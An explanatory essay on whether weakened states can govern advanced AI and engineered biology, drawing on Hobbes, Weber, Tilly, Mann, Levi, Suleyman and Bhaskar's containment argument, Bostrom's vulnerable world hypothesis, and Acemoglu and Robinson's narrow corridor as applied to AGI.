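# Can a weakened nation-state govern transformative technologies? State capacity, legitimacy and the bargain of security for obedience

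## What a state needs in order to govern

Governments claim a monopoly on force and ask their people for obedience, and in return they promise security and order. It is an open question whether they can keep that promise for advanced artificial intelligence and engineered biology (the deliberate redesign of living things, including bacteria and viruses), particularly where a government has lost administrative strength or public trust. The answer depends partly on what a state needs in order to govern at all, which political theorists and sociologists have written about extensively since the seventeenth century.

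### Obedience in exchange for protection

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them. "The end of Obedience is Protection," he wrote, using "end" to mean purpose. He concluded that a prisoner of war who has no other way to stay alive may accept his captor's offer of life and bodily freedom in return for submission, and that he then becomes the captor's subject. Hobbes also held that if a monarch grants his subjects a liberty that leaves him unable to protect them, the grant is void unless he gives up sovereignty altogether.

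In return for obedience, Hobbes's sovereign owes his subjects protection and very little else. They have authorised everything he does in advance, so when he puts an innocent man to death he offends God but does the victim no injury. He therefore loses his claim to obedience if he cannot protect his subjects, but mostly keeps it if he is cruel. Few people today would accept that a cruel sovereign keeps his claim, but the idea that a state must protect people to be owed obedience survives in modern arguments about technology. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, for example, calls the exchange of concentrated state power for security, order and prosperity the "grand bargain".

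Hobbes asked what subjects owe. In the lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state itself, by the means peculiar to it rather than by its purpose. A state is a body of people that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given ...". Security guards also use force, but only as far as the state allows. By "legitimate" Weber meant that people consider the force legitimate, not that he approved of it. He gave three reasons why they might consider it legitimate and obey: custom, as under a hereditary prince; devotion to an exceptional leader; and belief in the validity of the law and the offices it creates, which is what modern officials rely on.

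Besides people's belief in its right to rule, a state needs staff who carry out orders from day to day. Weber thought that fear of losing salary and status bound these staff to the ruler more tightly than belief did. A state also needs the material means of administration, such as weapons, stores and money, and Weber sorted states by who owns them. Where aristocrats owned their own, the ruler had to share power with them. The modern state took shape as monarchs took private armies and finances away from such people and gave the work to officials who, like factory workers, own none of the equipment they use.

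In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the American sociologist Charles Tilly compared European state-making to racketeering. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. Governments that provoke wars and then tax people for defence against them fit this definition fairly well. Tilly thought European rulers had acted more like "coercive and self-seeking entrepreneurs" than like parties to a social contract with the people they ruled.

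In the sequence Tilly proposed, a lord fights his neighbours and wins territory. Fighting takes men, food and money, which he has to get from the people he already controls, through plunder or regular taxation. To collect them, he must disarm, buy off or absorb the local magnates who resist. This effort leaves behind tax offices, courts, police forces and account-keepers that make the next war affordable, though nobody set out to build a nation-state. Tilly reports that British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and that French debt equalled about eighteen years of royal revenue by the time Louis XIV died in 1715. After wars, taxes and debt seldom fell back to their earlier levels.

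Ordinary people often resisted rulers' demands for soldiers and taxes. Where they resisted vigorously, the authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which then limited what later rulers could do. Resistance was much more effective when part of the ruling class joined in, as when the English gentry turned against Charles I. Because European rulers depended on their subjects for soldiers and taxes, subjects could obtain protection against the ruler, which Hobbes had left out of his bargain.

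Tilly warned that the essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", and it draws on only a few centuries of European history. It also follows the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe in treating legitimacy as the likelihood that other power-holders will back up a decision, which gives little weight to the assent of the governed. That definition may help explain how a king defeated a rival duke, but it is less useful for explaining why millions of people file honest tax returns.

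### Capacity, size and legitimacy

Political scientists call a government's ability to carry out its decisions state capacity. Researchers have stretched the term to cover many abilities, which Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, narrow to three that they consider essential to a modern state.

Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue. It is a good test of a state because, to tax incomes, officials must know who lives where and what they earn, and be able to trust their own collectors and pursue people who do not pay. Taxes on foreign trade are much easier to collect, so Hanson and Sigman treat heavy reliance on them as a sign of weakness. Coercive capacity is the ability to defend borders, keep order and enforce the law. A large army is weak evidence of it, since governments also build armies when they are in trouble. Administrative capacity, which regulators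 of a new technology rely on most, is the ability to develop policy, deliver services and regulate commerce. It requires technically competent officials, good records, and the means to monitor activity across the territory.

The three abilities support one another. Taxes pay for police and officials, who in turn make it possible to collect taxes. Hanson and Sigman looked for three separate dimensions in data on countries from 1960 to 2015, but their statistical analysis could reliably identify only one. Their data describe whole countries, however, and the gap between a rich, orderly state and one in a civil war probably hides finer differences, so the result does not show that every office of a capable state is capable. The sociologist Theda Skocpol wrote of "state capacities" in the plural because a state's abilities can vary so much from one field of policy to another. A government with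 an excellent tax authority may employ nobody who can judge whether an order for synthetic DNA is dangerous.

Capacity is also different from size. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whose distinction Hanson and Sigman adopt, separates the scope of a state (how much it tries to do) from its strength (how well it does it). His example is the United States, where the government attempts comparatively little but is very good at making and enforcing law in the areas it covers. Capacity also differs from will. If a state is good at collecting taxes, a low tax take reflects what politicians chose. Similarly, a country may lack a law on AI because its government could not have enforced one, or merely because legislators did not want one, and the two cases can look identical from outside.

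Legitimacy is distinct from capacity. Levi, Sacks and Tyler, in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, define it as popular acceptance of officials' right to govern, which normally brings a belief that their rules ought to be obeyed. A police state can have plenty of capacity and little legitimacy, while a freely elected government in a country just out of civil war may be widely accepted but have little capacity.

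In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, the political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) makes a further distinction between trustworthy and legitimate governments. A trustworthy government keeps its promises, makes and enforces decisions fairly, and delivers services. A legitimate one can justify who holds power, and what they do with it, by principles that the public widely accepts. Levi thinks a democratic government must be trustworthy to be legitimate, but that being trustworthy is not enough. Her examples are the United States under Donald Trump and Britain after the Brexit vote, where government kept working by objective standards while many people came to doubt its right to rule them.

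Good services do not reliably produce trust in government. Levi reviews studies in developing countries which found that rural people with poor services often trusted their government more than people with fairly decent services did. The best available explanation is that the rural people had expected less. If that holds more widely, a government could improve its services and still lose the trust of a public whose expectations rise faster.

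### Power to command and power to reach

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with a queen who shouts "off with his head" and is obeyed if the man is at hand. Once he is out of her sight, she has difficulty getting at him. Hanson and Sigman base their concept of state capacity on infrastructural power and deliberately exclude despotic power.

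In Mann's terms, the Roman emperor had strong despotic power but weak infrastructural power. His powers were in principle unlimited, apart from some business nominally reserved for the Senate. Yet he could not assess what an ordinary household in Gaul earned in a year, and he needed the help of other powerful groups to coordinate life in the provinces. A modern democracy has weak despotic power and strong infrastructural power. A prime minister cannot have a rival killed or seize his house, but her tax office can deduct tax from people's wages before they are paid, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850.

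Rulers may be able to hold both kinds of power at once. Mann's examples are Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, though he suspected that despotism had reduced the reach of each state somewhat, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He makes this point only in a parenthesis, but it gives some reason to doubt that a government short of capacity can compensate by giving more orders.

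Mann also observed that the techniques that extended the reach of states, such as literacy, coinage, standard weights and faster communications, spread through society generally. Merchants and other private groups therefore gained reach along with officials, and none of these techniques by itself determined who gained more. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a 2018 article in *Theory and Society* on the United States, describes infrastructural power as reciprocal between the state and private firms, and warns that in wartime it can be used for despotic ends.

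### Why trust makes enforcement cheaper

A government spends more on reaching people when it has to pursue more of them. Levi uses the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" for the obedience that keeps this cost down. The law requires people to comply and penalizes them if they do not, but they comply because they have confidence in the government and feel obligated to.

People who trust the government will comply if they believe it will make free-riders comply too, since few want to be the only ones complying. People who consider the government untrustworthy and illegitimate comply only under coercion. Levi expects people who see the government as both trustworthy and legitimate to comply even without assurances that others will, though she concedes that testing these cases against one another would be overwhelmingly difficult.

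Canada during the world wars offers a rough comparison. English speakers volunteered for the army in high numbers, while French speakers resisted. Both groups faced the same federal government, but the French speakers believed it had broken its promises on bilingual education, and they worried that officers would give orders in a language that not all of them spoke. Many also thought the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada itself was invaded. Levi calls volunteering "contingent consent" to distinguish it from compliance that the law compels, but the same lesson applies to laws people must obey, which is that a state can get far more from people who trust it than from people who do not.

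An invented example shows how large the effect on enforcement can be. Suppose a safety rule applies to 1,000 firms and inspectors can check 50 of them a year. A check always uncovers any violation, and the fine is four times the cost of complying. A firm that thinks only about money will comply if its chance of being checked is at least 25%, because at 25% the expected fine equals the cost of complying.

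If no firm complies willingly and the inspectors spread their visits evenly, each firm's chance of a check is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The expected fine is then a fifth of the cost of complying, so every firm breaks the rule. If 900 of the firms instead comply because they trust the regulator and think the rule fair, the same number of inspectors can concentrate on the other 100, whose chance of a check rises to 50%. With the fine unchanged, the expected fine for those 100 is twice the cost of complying, so they comply too.

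This assumes that the inspectors can tell which 100 firms to visit, perhaps from missing paperwork or past offences. If they have to choose their 50 visits at random from the whole list, the unwilling firms again face a 5% chance of a visit and carry on as before, though the other 900 still comply out of trust. Good information about which firms are likely to cheat is therefore worth as much to this regulator as more inspectors.

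With 50 checks a year, the inspectors can check a quarter of 200 firms, so they can hold at most 200 unwilling firms to the rule. Without trust, they could watch 200 firms and leave the other 800 unchecked. To cover everyone, the government would have to pay for 250 checks a year, five times as many, or raise the fine to twenty times the cost of complying, more than some firms could pay.

The trouble starts well before trust runs out. If the share of firms willing to comply falls from 90% to 70%, the state has 300 firms to watch, and at least 100 of them can break the rule in plain view of the 700 bearing the cost of compliance. Levi's account predicts that some of the 700 will then stop complying, leaving even more firms to watch. In taxation, *Voluntary Tax Compliance*, a chapter on why people pay, notes that widespread evasion makes cheating more expensive to detect and stop, and distorts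 how the tax burden is shared, to the disadvantage of taxpayers who follow the rules.

The process can also strengthen a government. Levi describes work with Audrey Sacks and Tom Tyler that found signs of a "virtuous circle" in African survey data. In this circle, trustworthy government encourages people to see it as legitimate, which makes them readier to comply and gives the government the means to provide more. The surveys recorded whether people said they were willing to pay tax, so they cannot show how many did.

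### Why AI and engineered biology are hard cases

AI and engineered biology make nearly every number in the example worse. Both have very wide uses. The same AI model can help a hospital draft letters and help a criminal write malicious code, and some of the methods for developing a vaccine would also help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. A regulator therefore cannot simply ban the tool and has to monitor a great many users, nearly all of them harmless. Both technologies also get cheaper. What only a few companies or laboratories can afford at first may be within reach of a small group some years later, and that group may not be on any register or give inspectors a reason to visit. Most of the people who understand these technologies best work in companies and universities, so a government may have to ask the firms it regulates for the expertise, equipment and access it needs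 to check on them. This puts it in something like the position of Weber's lord, who had to share power with an aristocracy that controlled its own means of administration. And while a tax authority can tolerate a few percent of evaders, one violation involving a pathogen that spreads from person to person might do most of the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

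## The case that only states can contain these technologies and that states are too weak

Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), argue that governments are the best hope of controlling AI and engineered biology, and that they are in poor condition to do it. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. By "containment" they mean the ability to monitor and limit a technology, and if need be to shut it down. Their argument has four premises:

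1. Useful technologies become cheaper and easier to use, and they spread widely by default.
2. AI and synthetic biology are unusually hard to contain, because they are general, evolve fast, let a few people affect a great many, and are increasingly autonomous.
3. Only states can coordinate containment.
4. States are losing trust and competence, and these technologies will weaken them further.

If all four hold, containment will fail unless states change. Suleyman and Bhaskar call their first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible". The "must" conveys how much they think is at stake, but any reason to expect success would have to come from their remedies.

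### Why the technologies are hard to hold back

The evidence that technologies spread by default is mostly historical. In the containment chapter of *The Coming Wave*, excerpted by Rowe (2025) in *From the Page*, Suleyman describes inventors who lost control of their inventions. Edison, for example, meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music. Brad Worley, reviewing the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, reports that it counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread across the world.

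A list like that cannot show how often societies have held a technology back, because it leaves out any that never spread. Governments have also phased out the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and only nine states have nuclear weapons, though these are partial exceptions. The premise still holds if "by default" means that technologies spread unless someone works hard to stop them.

AI and synthetic biology would be harder to contain than most technologies. They are too widely useful to ban, and they change so fast that a rule written for one generation may not cover the next, which scholars of technology law call the pacing problem. As they become more autonomous, the law has fewer human decisions to influence. Governments and companies also have strong reasons to keep developing them, since they compete for power and profit, and researchers like to publish.

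Asymmetry, the power of a few people to harm a great many, is the most worrying of the four features. Suleyman recalls a seminar at which a professor showed how quickly DNA printers were getting cheaper and said that one person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Others objected that such diseases must be hard to make and that someone could surely secure the databases and the machines. Suleyman attributes their reaction to "pessimism aversion", his name for the habit of looking away from dark possibilities. He may be right about their motives, but their objections were about biology and engineering and could be true regardless. In telling the story, he does not say how the professor arrived at a billion.

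For AI, he worries about the open release of models, which lets anyone download and modify them. In a 2023 interview with the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he said that if companies kept releasing every new generation this way, small groups would acquire "state-like powers". He thought the models of the time were harmless enough to release, and he expected open models to stay two to three years behind the best ones for at least five years. By late 2026 the gap was only months, so in this respect the technology has spread faster than he predicted.

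### Why the task falls to states

Suleyman and Bhaskar call the nation-state "the most important actor" in containment, which is weaker than claiming that only states can do it. The stronger claim depends on whether others can do it too, and Suleyman had tried inside a company. He told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of selling the company to Google. Google later announced a nine-member outside ethics board that could not block a technology and would see only what the company chose to show it. The board collapsed within about a week, after protests over one member's past remarks about gay and transgender people led several others to resign. The parent company then lost interest in a plan to turn DeepMind into a separate body with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected.

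This is one failure at one company, told by someone on the losing side. But it illustrates a general weakness of voluntary oversight, which is that the company can end it when it becomes a nuisance. To bind a company that wants to stop cooperating, an overseer needs legal power, which comes from states, acting alone or together. The third premise is fairly secure if it means only that private bodies cannot force unwilling companies to comply, since they would still have plenty to do.

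In Suleyman and Bhaskar's version of the grand bargain, citizens also expect the state to use new technologies while limiting their harmful side effects. A government that fails to contain these technologies has therefore broken its side of the bargain, and by Hobbes's reasoning, people no longer owe obedience to a government that can no longer protect them.

### How the technologies could weaken the state

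Suleyman and Bhaskar use the term "fragility amplifiers" for uses and effects of the new technologies that would destabilize states already in trouble. They list new forms of violence, floods of misinformation, disappearing jobs and catastrophic accidents.

Each shock would damage something a state needs to govern. If a small group can attack a hospital system or release a pathogen, the government's promise of protection loses its value. Misinformation can persuade people that a trustworthy government is cheating them, so fewer comply willingly. Job losses cut revenue from wage taxes just as more people need support. After a serious accident, the public may blame the officials who allowed the technology. A state that suffers these shocks is less able to contain the technologies that caused them, which makes further shocks more likely.

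The evidence for how far this has already gone is data on trust, revenue and public order, and the fourth premise can be no firmer than those data. The technologies could also help governments, for instance to catch tax evaders or speed up the work of a short-staffed agency. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect power to spread out and concentrate at the same time, and they fear a different failure from each.

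One possible outcome is a hollowed-out state, which still passes laws and holds elections but can no longer keep order because too many others have powers that once belonged only to governments. Shortly before Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Suleyman wrote in The House's *Policymakers need a plan to contain AI or risk dire consequences* that capabilities then reserved for governments and billionaires would soon be available to everyone, "from retirees in Derby to street kids in Delhi". The other is an overbearing state, which watches everyone all the time to prevent a catastrophe. Fear of the first could easily produce the second, since frightened people will accept a great deal of surveillance.

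Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the spread of power is the main threat to the nation-state, but that the misuse of centralised power is "equally bad". He wants a "shackled Leviathan", the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's term for a state strong enough to keep order but held in check by its society. The book calls the route between the two failures a "narrow path", which gets harder to follow as the technologies become cheaper. It argues that a general moratorium is not a way out, because states and companies are unlikely to give up such valuable technologies and societies that stop innovating tend to collapse.

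### Ten remedies and the state they assume

Bhaskar and Suleyman, summarising the book for the Next Big Idea Club, list ten remedies, which they picture as concentric layers. The remedies vary considerably in how much they require of a government.

| Remedy | What it involves | Does it need a capable state? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Much more research on making AI and biology safe | Partly, for funding |
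| Audits | Outside checks that safety measures work | Partly, to force companies to open up |
| Chokepoints | Controls on scarce inputs, to buy time | Yes |
| Makers | Critics who help to build the technology | No |
| Businesses | Company structures that reward more than profit | Partly, if the law has to require them |
| Governments | Licences, standards and expertise inside the state | Yes |
| Treaties | Agreements between states, and new global institutions | Yes, in several countries at once |
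| Culture | More caution among researchers and engineers | No |
| Movements | Public pressure for containment | No, though someone has to respond to it |
| Coherence | Making the other nine fit together | Yes, since someone has to coordinate them |

Four of the ten measures need a state that can already do difficult things well, and three more need one to some degree. Critics, engineers and campaigners could carry out the other three under a weak government, but those three measures would do little to stop someone determined to cause harm.

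The argument is not strictly circular, because it doesn't assume what it sets out to prove. It can look circular because it relies on states to contain technologies that they are now too weak to contain, but its remedies depend on states becoming stronger. It lacks an account of how a weak government could become strong enough to carry them out.

A weak state could still build capacity, as the lords in Tilly's account did when war forced them to set up tax offices. Capacity also varies by field, so a government that runs its railways badly might still assemble a good team to test AI models.

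Chokepoints are probably the best place to begin, because they require the least state capacity at the start. A chokepoint is a scarce input or small group of suppliers that a technology depends on, such as the few companies that make the most advanced AI chips. A government needs far fewer officials to watch those companies than to watch everyone who uses AI. Controlling the supply slows the technology's spread, which gives the government time to hire experts who can audit developers and check whether other countries are keeping to a treaty. If it takes three years to build a competent inspectorate, the chokepoint has to hold for at least that long, or the technology will spread before the inspectors are ready.

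Chokepoints restrict access only partly, however. Suleyman thought in 2023 that American export controls were not slowing Chinese AI developers much, because they could buy more of the weaker chips still available to them. He expected losing access to the next generation of chips to slow them considerably more.

The programme is therefore demanding, and how demanding depends on how quickly the fragility amplifiers weaken states and how quickly states can build new capacity. It would be self-defeating only if the weakening were faster.

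### What the reviewers objected to

Worley, a US Air Force captain, thinks the book overstates the threat. He finds its worst cases plausible, including deep surveillance states and companies as dominant as the East India Company once was, but thinks it neglects that societies may adapt to the technologies gradually. Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that each catastrophe may be unlikely, but argue that even a slim chance of such large harms calls for urgent attention. This is a fair answer to someone who merely thinks disaster improbable, but not to Worley, since gradual adaptation could make the slim chance much slimmer. It also leaves open how much money or liberty people should give up to reduce that chance.

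Suleyman's job gives readers another reason to wonder whether he exaggerates. He ran the start-up Inflection AI when the book came out and now leads Microsoft AI. People who sell a technology can gain when others believe it is immensely powerful, and large companies can gain from rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. Suleyman admitted that his wish to restrict open models was "a bit of a total conflict of interest".

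That is a good reason to look for independent evidence wherever his advice would help a large AI company, as limits on open release would, but it does not make his premises false. Some of his remedies, such as compulsory audits and licences, would also cost his employer money and restrict what it can do.

Inflection, his AI company, was building one of the world's largest supercomputers when 80,000 Hours asked him whether it was speeding up a race he wanted to slow. He replied that others would develop the models whether or not he took part. He may well be right about any single company, but every developer can say the same, and if they all do, nobody slows down. His answer supports rules that bind everyone more than it supports trusting the companies that take part.

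Other objections concern the remedies. Worley calls most of the ten steps grandiose and largely unattainable because of their cost and bureaucracy, and points out that Suleyman himself admits they are close to impossible. In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review for Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs find many of the proposals naive. Their main example is Suleyman's call for an "Apollo program" on AI safety and biosafety. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. Engineers knew what reaching the moon meant and could tell when they had done it. Making AI safe across the world is closer to ending poverty, because people disagree about what the problem is and many have reasons to resist a solution.

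Mitcham and Fuchs also ask whom the book means by the "we" it keeps urging to act, since the word sometimes refers to AI researchers, sometimes to the West and sometimes to all of humanity. Suleyman already acknowledges in the book that no functioning "we" exists, and he proposes to build one through social movements. His answer is honest, but it adds another large task to an already long list.

In their 2025 review for Joint Force Quarterly, Khooshabeh, a cognitive scientist at a US Army laboratory, and Underwood, an Army colonel, accept Suleyman's account of the problem but think he relies on the wrong institution. They argue that almost anyone may eventually be able to use an advance made in China or the United States, so no country should expect to contain it alone. They want states to give up some sovereignty to cooperate, and the options they consider go as far as an international government.

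The objection is right about the limits of a single state, since a pathogen released in one country can kill people in another. But the ten remedies already include treaties, which makes the objection less damaging. Even if governments agree on a treaty about laboratories, someone still has to inspect them, usually officials of the host country. International containment therefore needs states that are capable as well as agreement among them.

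### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, had already argued for tighter control within states and stronger cooperation between them. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black one would, by default, destroy the civilisation that drew it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

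To show what he means by luck, he imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce, so only states have managed to build them. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that bombs would be so hard to make. If they had been easy to make, governments could not have kept the method secret for long or collected all the glass.

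Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. He argues that nobody has grounds to be confident the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

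The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cause mass destruction even if doing so greatly harmed them.

Bostrom asks so much of the police because stopping nearly everyone in this group would not be enough. If one person in a million belongs to it, a world of eight billion people contains 8,000 of them, and police who stopped 99 percent would still miss 80. If each of the 80 can destroy a city, 80 cities could be lost, and if each can start a pandemic that kills billions, the police cannot miss even one. Harsh penalties would not deter people who do not care what happens to them. Bostrom also doubts that persuasion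 would help much, and guesses that halving the group's size might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

He concludes that only "preventive policing", surveillance good enough to catch people while they are still preparing, could deal with such inventions in general. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

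Surveillance of citizens does not help when the danger comes from governments, such as when a new weapon gives a decisive advantage to whichever country strikes first. One state's police also cannot deal with a laboratory in a country that refuses to monitor its own citizens. Bostrom therefore also wants global governance strong enough to make states cooperate in such cases.

Bostrom's standard is much higher than Suleyman's. Suleyman worries that states have lost trust and competence, which suggests they might regain both. By Bostrom's standard, no state has ever been strong enough, since even well-run countries with trusted governments have murders every year. If Bostrom is right, the world would still be vulnerable even if states fully regained trust.

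### Objections to Bostrom's remedy

The obvious objection is that total surveillance and world government could do more harm than the technologies they are meant to contain. Total surveillance would help a despot crush any revolt and let an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters. A world government that fell into bad hands might last indefinitely, with no other country left to show that people could live better. Bostrom concedes these dangers and doesn't say whether they outweigh the benefits. He claims only that the possibility of a black ball is an additional reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that this reason should count roughly in proportion to how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Since he treats its truth as an open question, people can accept his reasoning and still reject the surveillance.

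Bostrom argues against waiting until a specific danger appears, because a reliable system would take many years to build and there might be only days of warning. He also notes that decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament. One compromise is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he acknowledges that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it fully on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates. He adds that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

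This reply depends on the independent parties staying independent, perhaps for generations and under governments nobody can foresee. A state with strong courts and a trusted civil service might manage that. In a state like the one Suleyman describes, where both have decayed, the safeguards would be among the first things to fail, leaving the cameras running without them.

Stronger policing could also increase the dangers it is meant to reduce. Constant surveillance might radicalise some of the people under it, giving the police more people to catch. Bostrom himself notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. He thinks that without effective global governance, better control at home could make wars between states more likely.

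The urn metaphor can also mislead, because it implies that an invention is harmless or fatal from the start. The damage a new pathogen does depends partly on whether vaccines and air filters are ready for it. Bostrom accepts this, and recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences are ready first.

Bostrom also proposes steps much less sweeping than watching everyone. Governments could check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, require suppliers to know their customers, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He warns that these measures would cover only some possible dangers, and perhaps only for a while. But they are ordinary regulation, and a government could attempt them with much less power than his general solution requires.

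## The case that powerful AI could leave states either too strong or too weak

Suleyman fears both a weakened state and an overbearing one. He borrows the idea of a "shackled Leviathan" from Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), whose theory explains how a country could slide towards either and why giving the state more power does not always help. Three writers on government and AI have since applied the theory to machines that could do most of an official's job.

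Acemoglu and Robinson place each country on a graph, with the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state on the vertical. By the power of society they mean people's ability to organise and act together through elections, strikes and protests. A country whose state is much stronger than its society has a "despotic Leviathan", and Robinson told Prospect that China is an example. Where society is much stronger, the Leviathan is "absent", as he thinks it more or less is in Yemen and Lebanon. People in such societies escape a despot, but the customs that keep the peace in place of a state can restrict them just as tightly, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the "cage of norms".

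The corridor lies between the two, where state and society can each check the other and people live freely under a shackled Leviathan. To stay there, people have to organise better to control the state whenever it takes on new work, and once they can control it they are readier to trust it with more. Acemoglu and Robinson call this race the "Red Queen effect", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Countries can also fall out of the corridor. *State-in-Society 2.0*, by the political scientist Yuhua Wang, summarises Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Weimar Germany, where landowners feared they would lose their estates under democracy, and state and society tried to destroy each other instead of cooperating.

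### Why strengthening the state can backfire

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2022) models the theory mathematically. An elite controls the state, which has capacity *s*, and society has capacity *x*, each between 0 and 1. Both capacities decay unless the elite and society keep investing in them. The two sides fight over the country's income, and the elite wins if *s* is at least *x* + σ, where σ is luck, equally likely to favour either side.

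The odds depend only on the gap between *s* and *x*, and extra capacity changes them most when the gap is small. Suppose that for evenly matched sides, one more unit of capacity raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If the state already wins 95% of the time, another unit might add only one percentage point for whichever side builds it. Both sides therefore keep investing when they are evenly matched and ease off when they are badly mismatched. The weaker side also needs more investment to add capacity because it starts from a low base, without a tax office or a national association to build on.

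The model has three stable outcomes. In the first, state and society both reach full capacity. In the second, a despotic state dominates a society that has no capacity, and in the third, society dominates a state that has none. The despotic state ends up with less capacity than a state kept in check by a strong society, because rulers who face no opposition have little reason to build more. Mann suspected something similar of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

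A war or new technology that strengthens only the state can start the Red Queen race where society was dominant, because it brings the two closer to balance. If they were already balanced, the same boost can put the state so far ahead that society stops competing. The wars Tilly described could therefore build very different states, depending on the balance beforehand.

Swiss cantons had assemblies and a tradition of sworn pacts, and they kept both when the Habsburg threat pushed them to unite. In Brandenburg-Prussia, the Elector Frederick William persuaded the representative Estates in 1653 to grant him 530,000 thalers over six years. His own officials would collect the money, which gave him the beginnings of a bureaucracy. He was soon taxing without the Estates' consent, and by 1659 they handled only local business. Montenegro's clans revolted when their prince tried to raise taxes in 1853,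 and Montenegro never developed much of a state despite continual war with the Ottomans.

A government that acquires new powers to contain AI could repeat the Elector's move unless something strengthens the public at the same time. But the traps in the model exist only when people are fairly impatient. If both sides care enough about the distant future, every country ends up with a strong state and a strong society, wherever it starts.

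### How AI could push in both directions

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push a free country out of the corridor on either side. They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The danger is despotism if governments make better use of AGI than anyone else, but if it spreads faster among private groups, governments may lose the ability to govern.

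Whether AI strengthens or weakens states depends largely on legibility, the anthropologist James C. Scott's term for how much of society officials can see and record. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, so they keep birth registers and require companies to file accounts. AI could let them follow people's behaviour in real time. But people could also use AI to hide behind complex financial structures or invented identities, and billions of AI agents acting for their owners might produce more activity than any agency could follow. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race". Electronic payments have already helped to shrink black markets in countries like India, while cryptocurrencies have given money launderers new options.

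The state could win the race against some parties and lose it to others. A tax authority might see every payment to a nurse but lose track of a company with better software than its own. The state would then be close to despotic for the nurse and close to absent for the company, so a single point on the graph could not represent both relationships.

Enforcement also requires states to act on the information they gather. Bullock and colleagues cite a field trial in which a machine-learning model identified bogus firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department was still slow and inconsistent in following up because it had no clear process for doing so. Such administrative weakness might delay a slide into despotism, but it would also make AI less useful to a weak state.

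AI makes monitoring much cheaper, which helps governments that can act on what they see. Police now review camera footage after someone reports a crime, but software could watch every feed continuously. The inspectors in the earlier example could check only 50 of 1,000 firms a year. If AI cut the cost of a check to a twentieth, the same budget would cover all 1,000, and the regulator would no longer depend on firms' willingness to comply.

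Bullock and colleagues call the extreme case "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities punish even trivial breaches every time. Many laws work tolerably only because officials let some breaches pass, so perfect enforcement could be oppressive and could also keep outdated rules in place. Existing penalties could also become too severe. The inspectors needed a fine of four times the cost of complying because they caught so few offenders. If they caught everyone, a fine equal to that cost would be enough, so keeping the old fine would make the law much harsher without a vote in the legislature.

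### The Tesla recall

Bullock and colleagues illustrate what happens to official discretion with a 2022 recall of Tesla cars that rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions. Bullock and colleagues think the law forbids it so that traffic officers can decide which cases deserve a ticket. They write that Tesla's software learned the habit from data on human driving, and that the recall held it to a level of compliance that would seem draconian for people.

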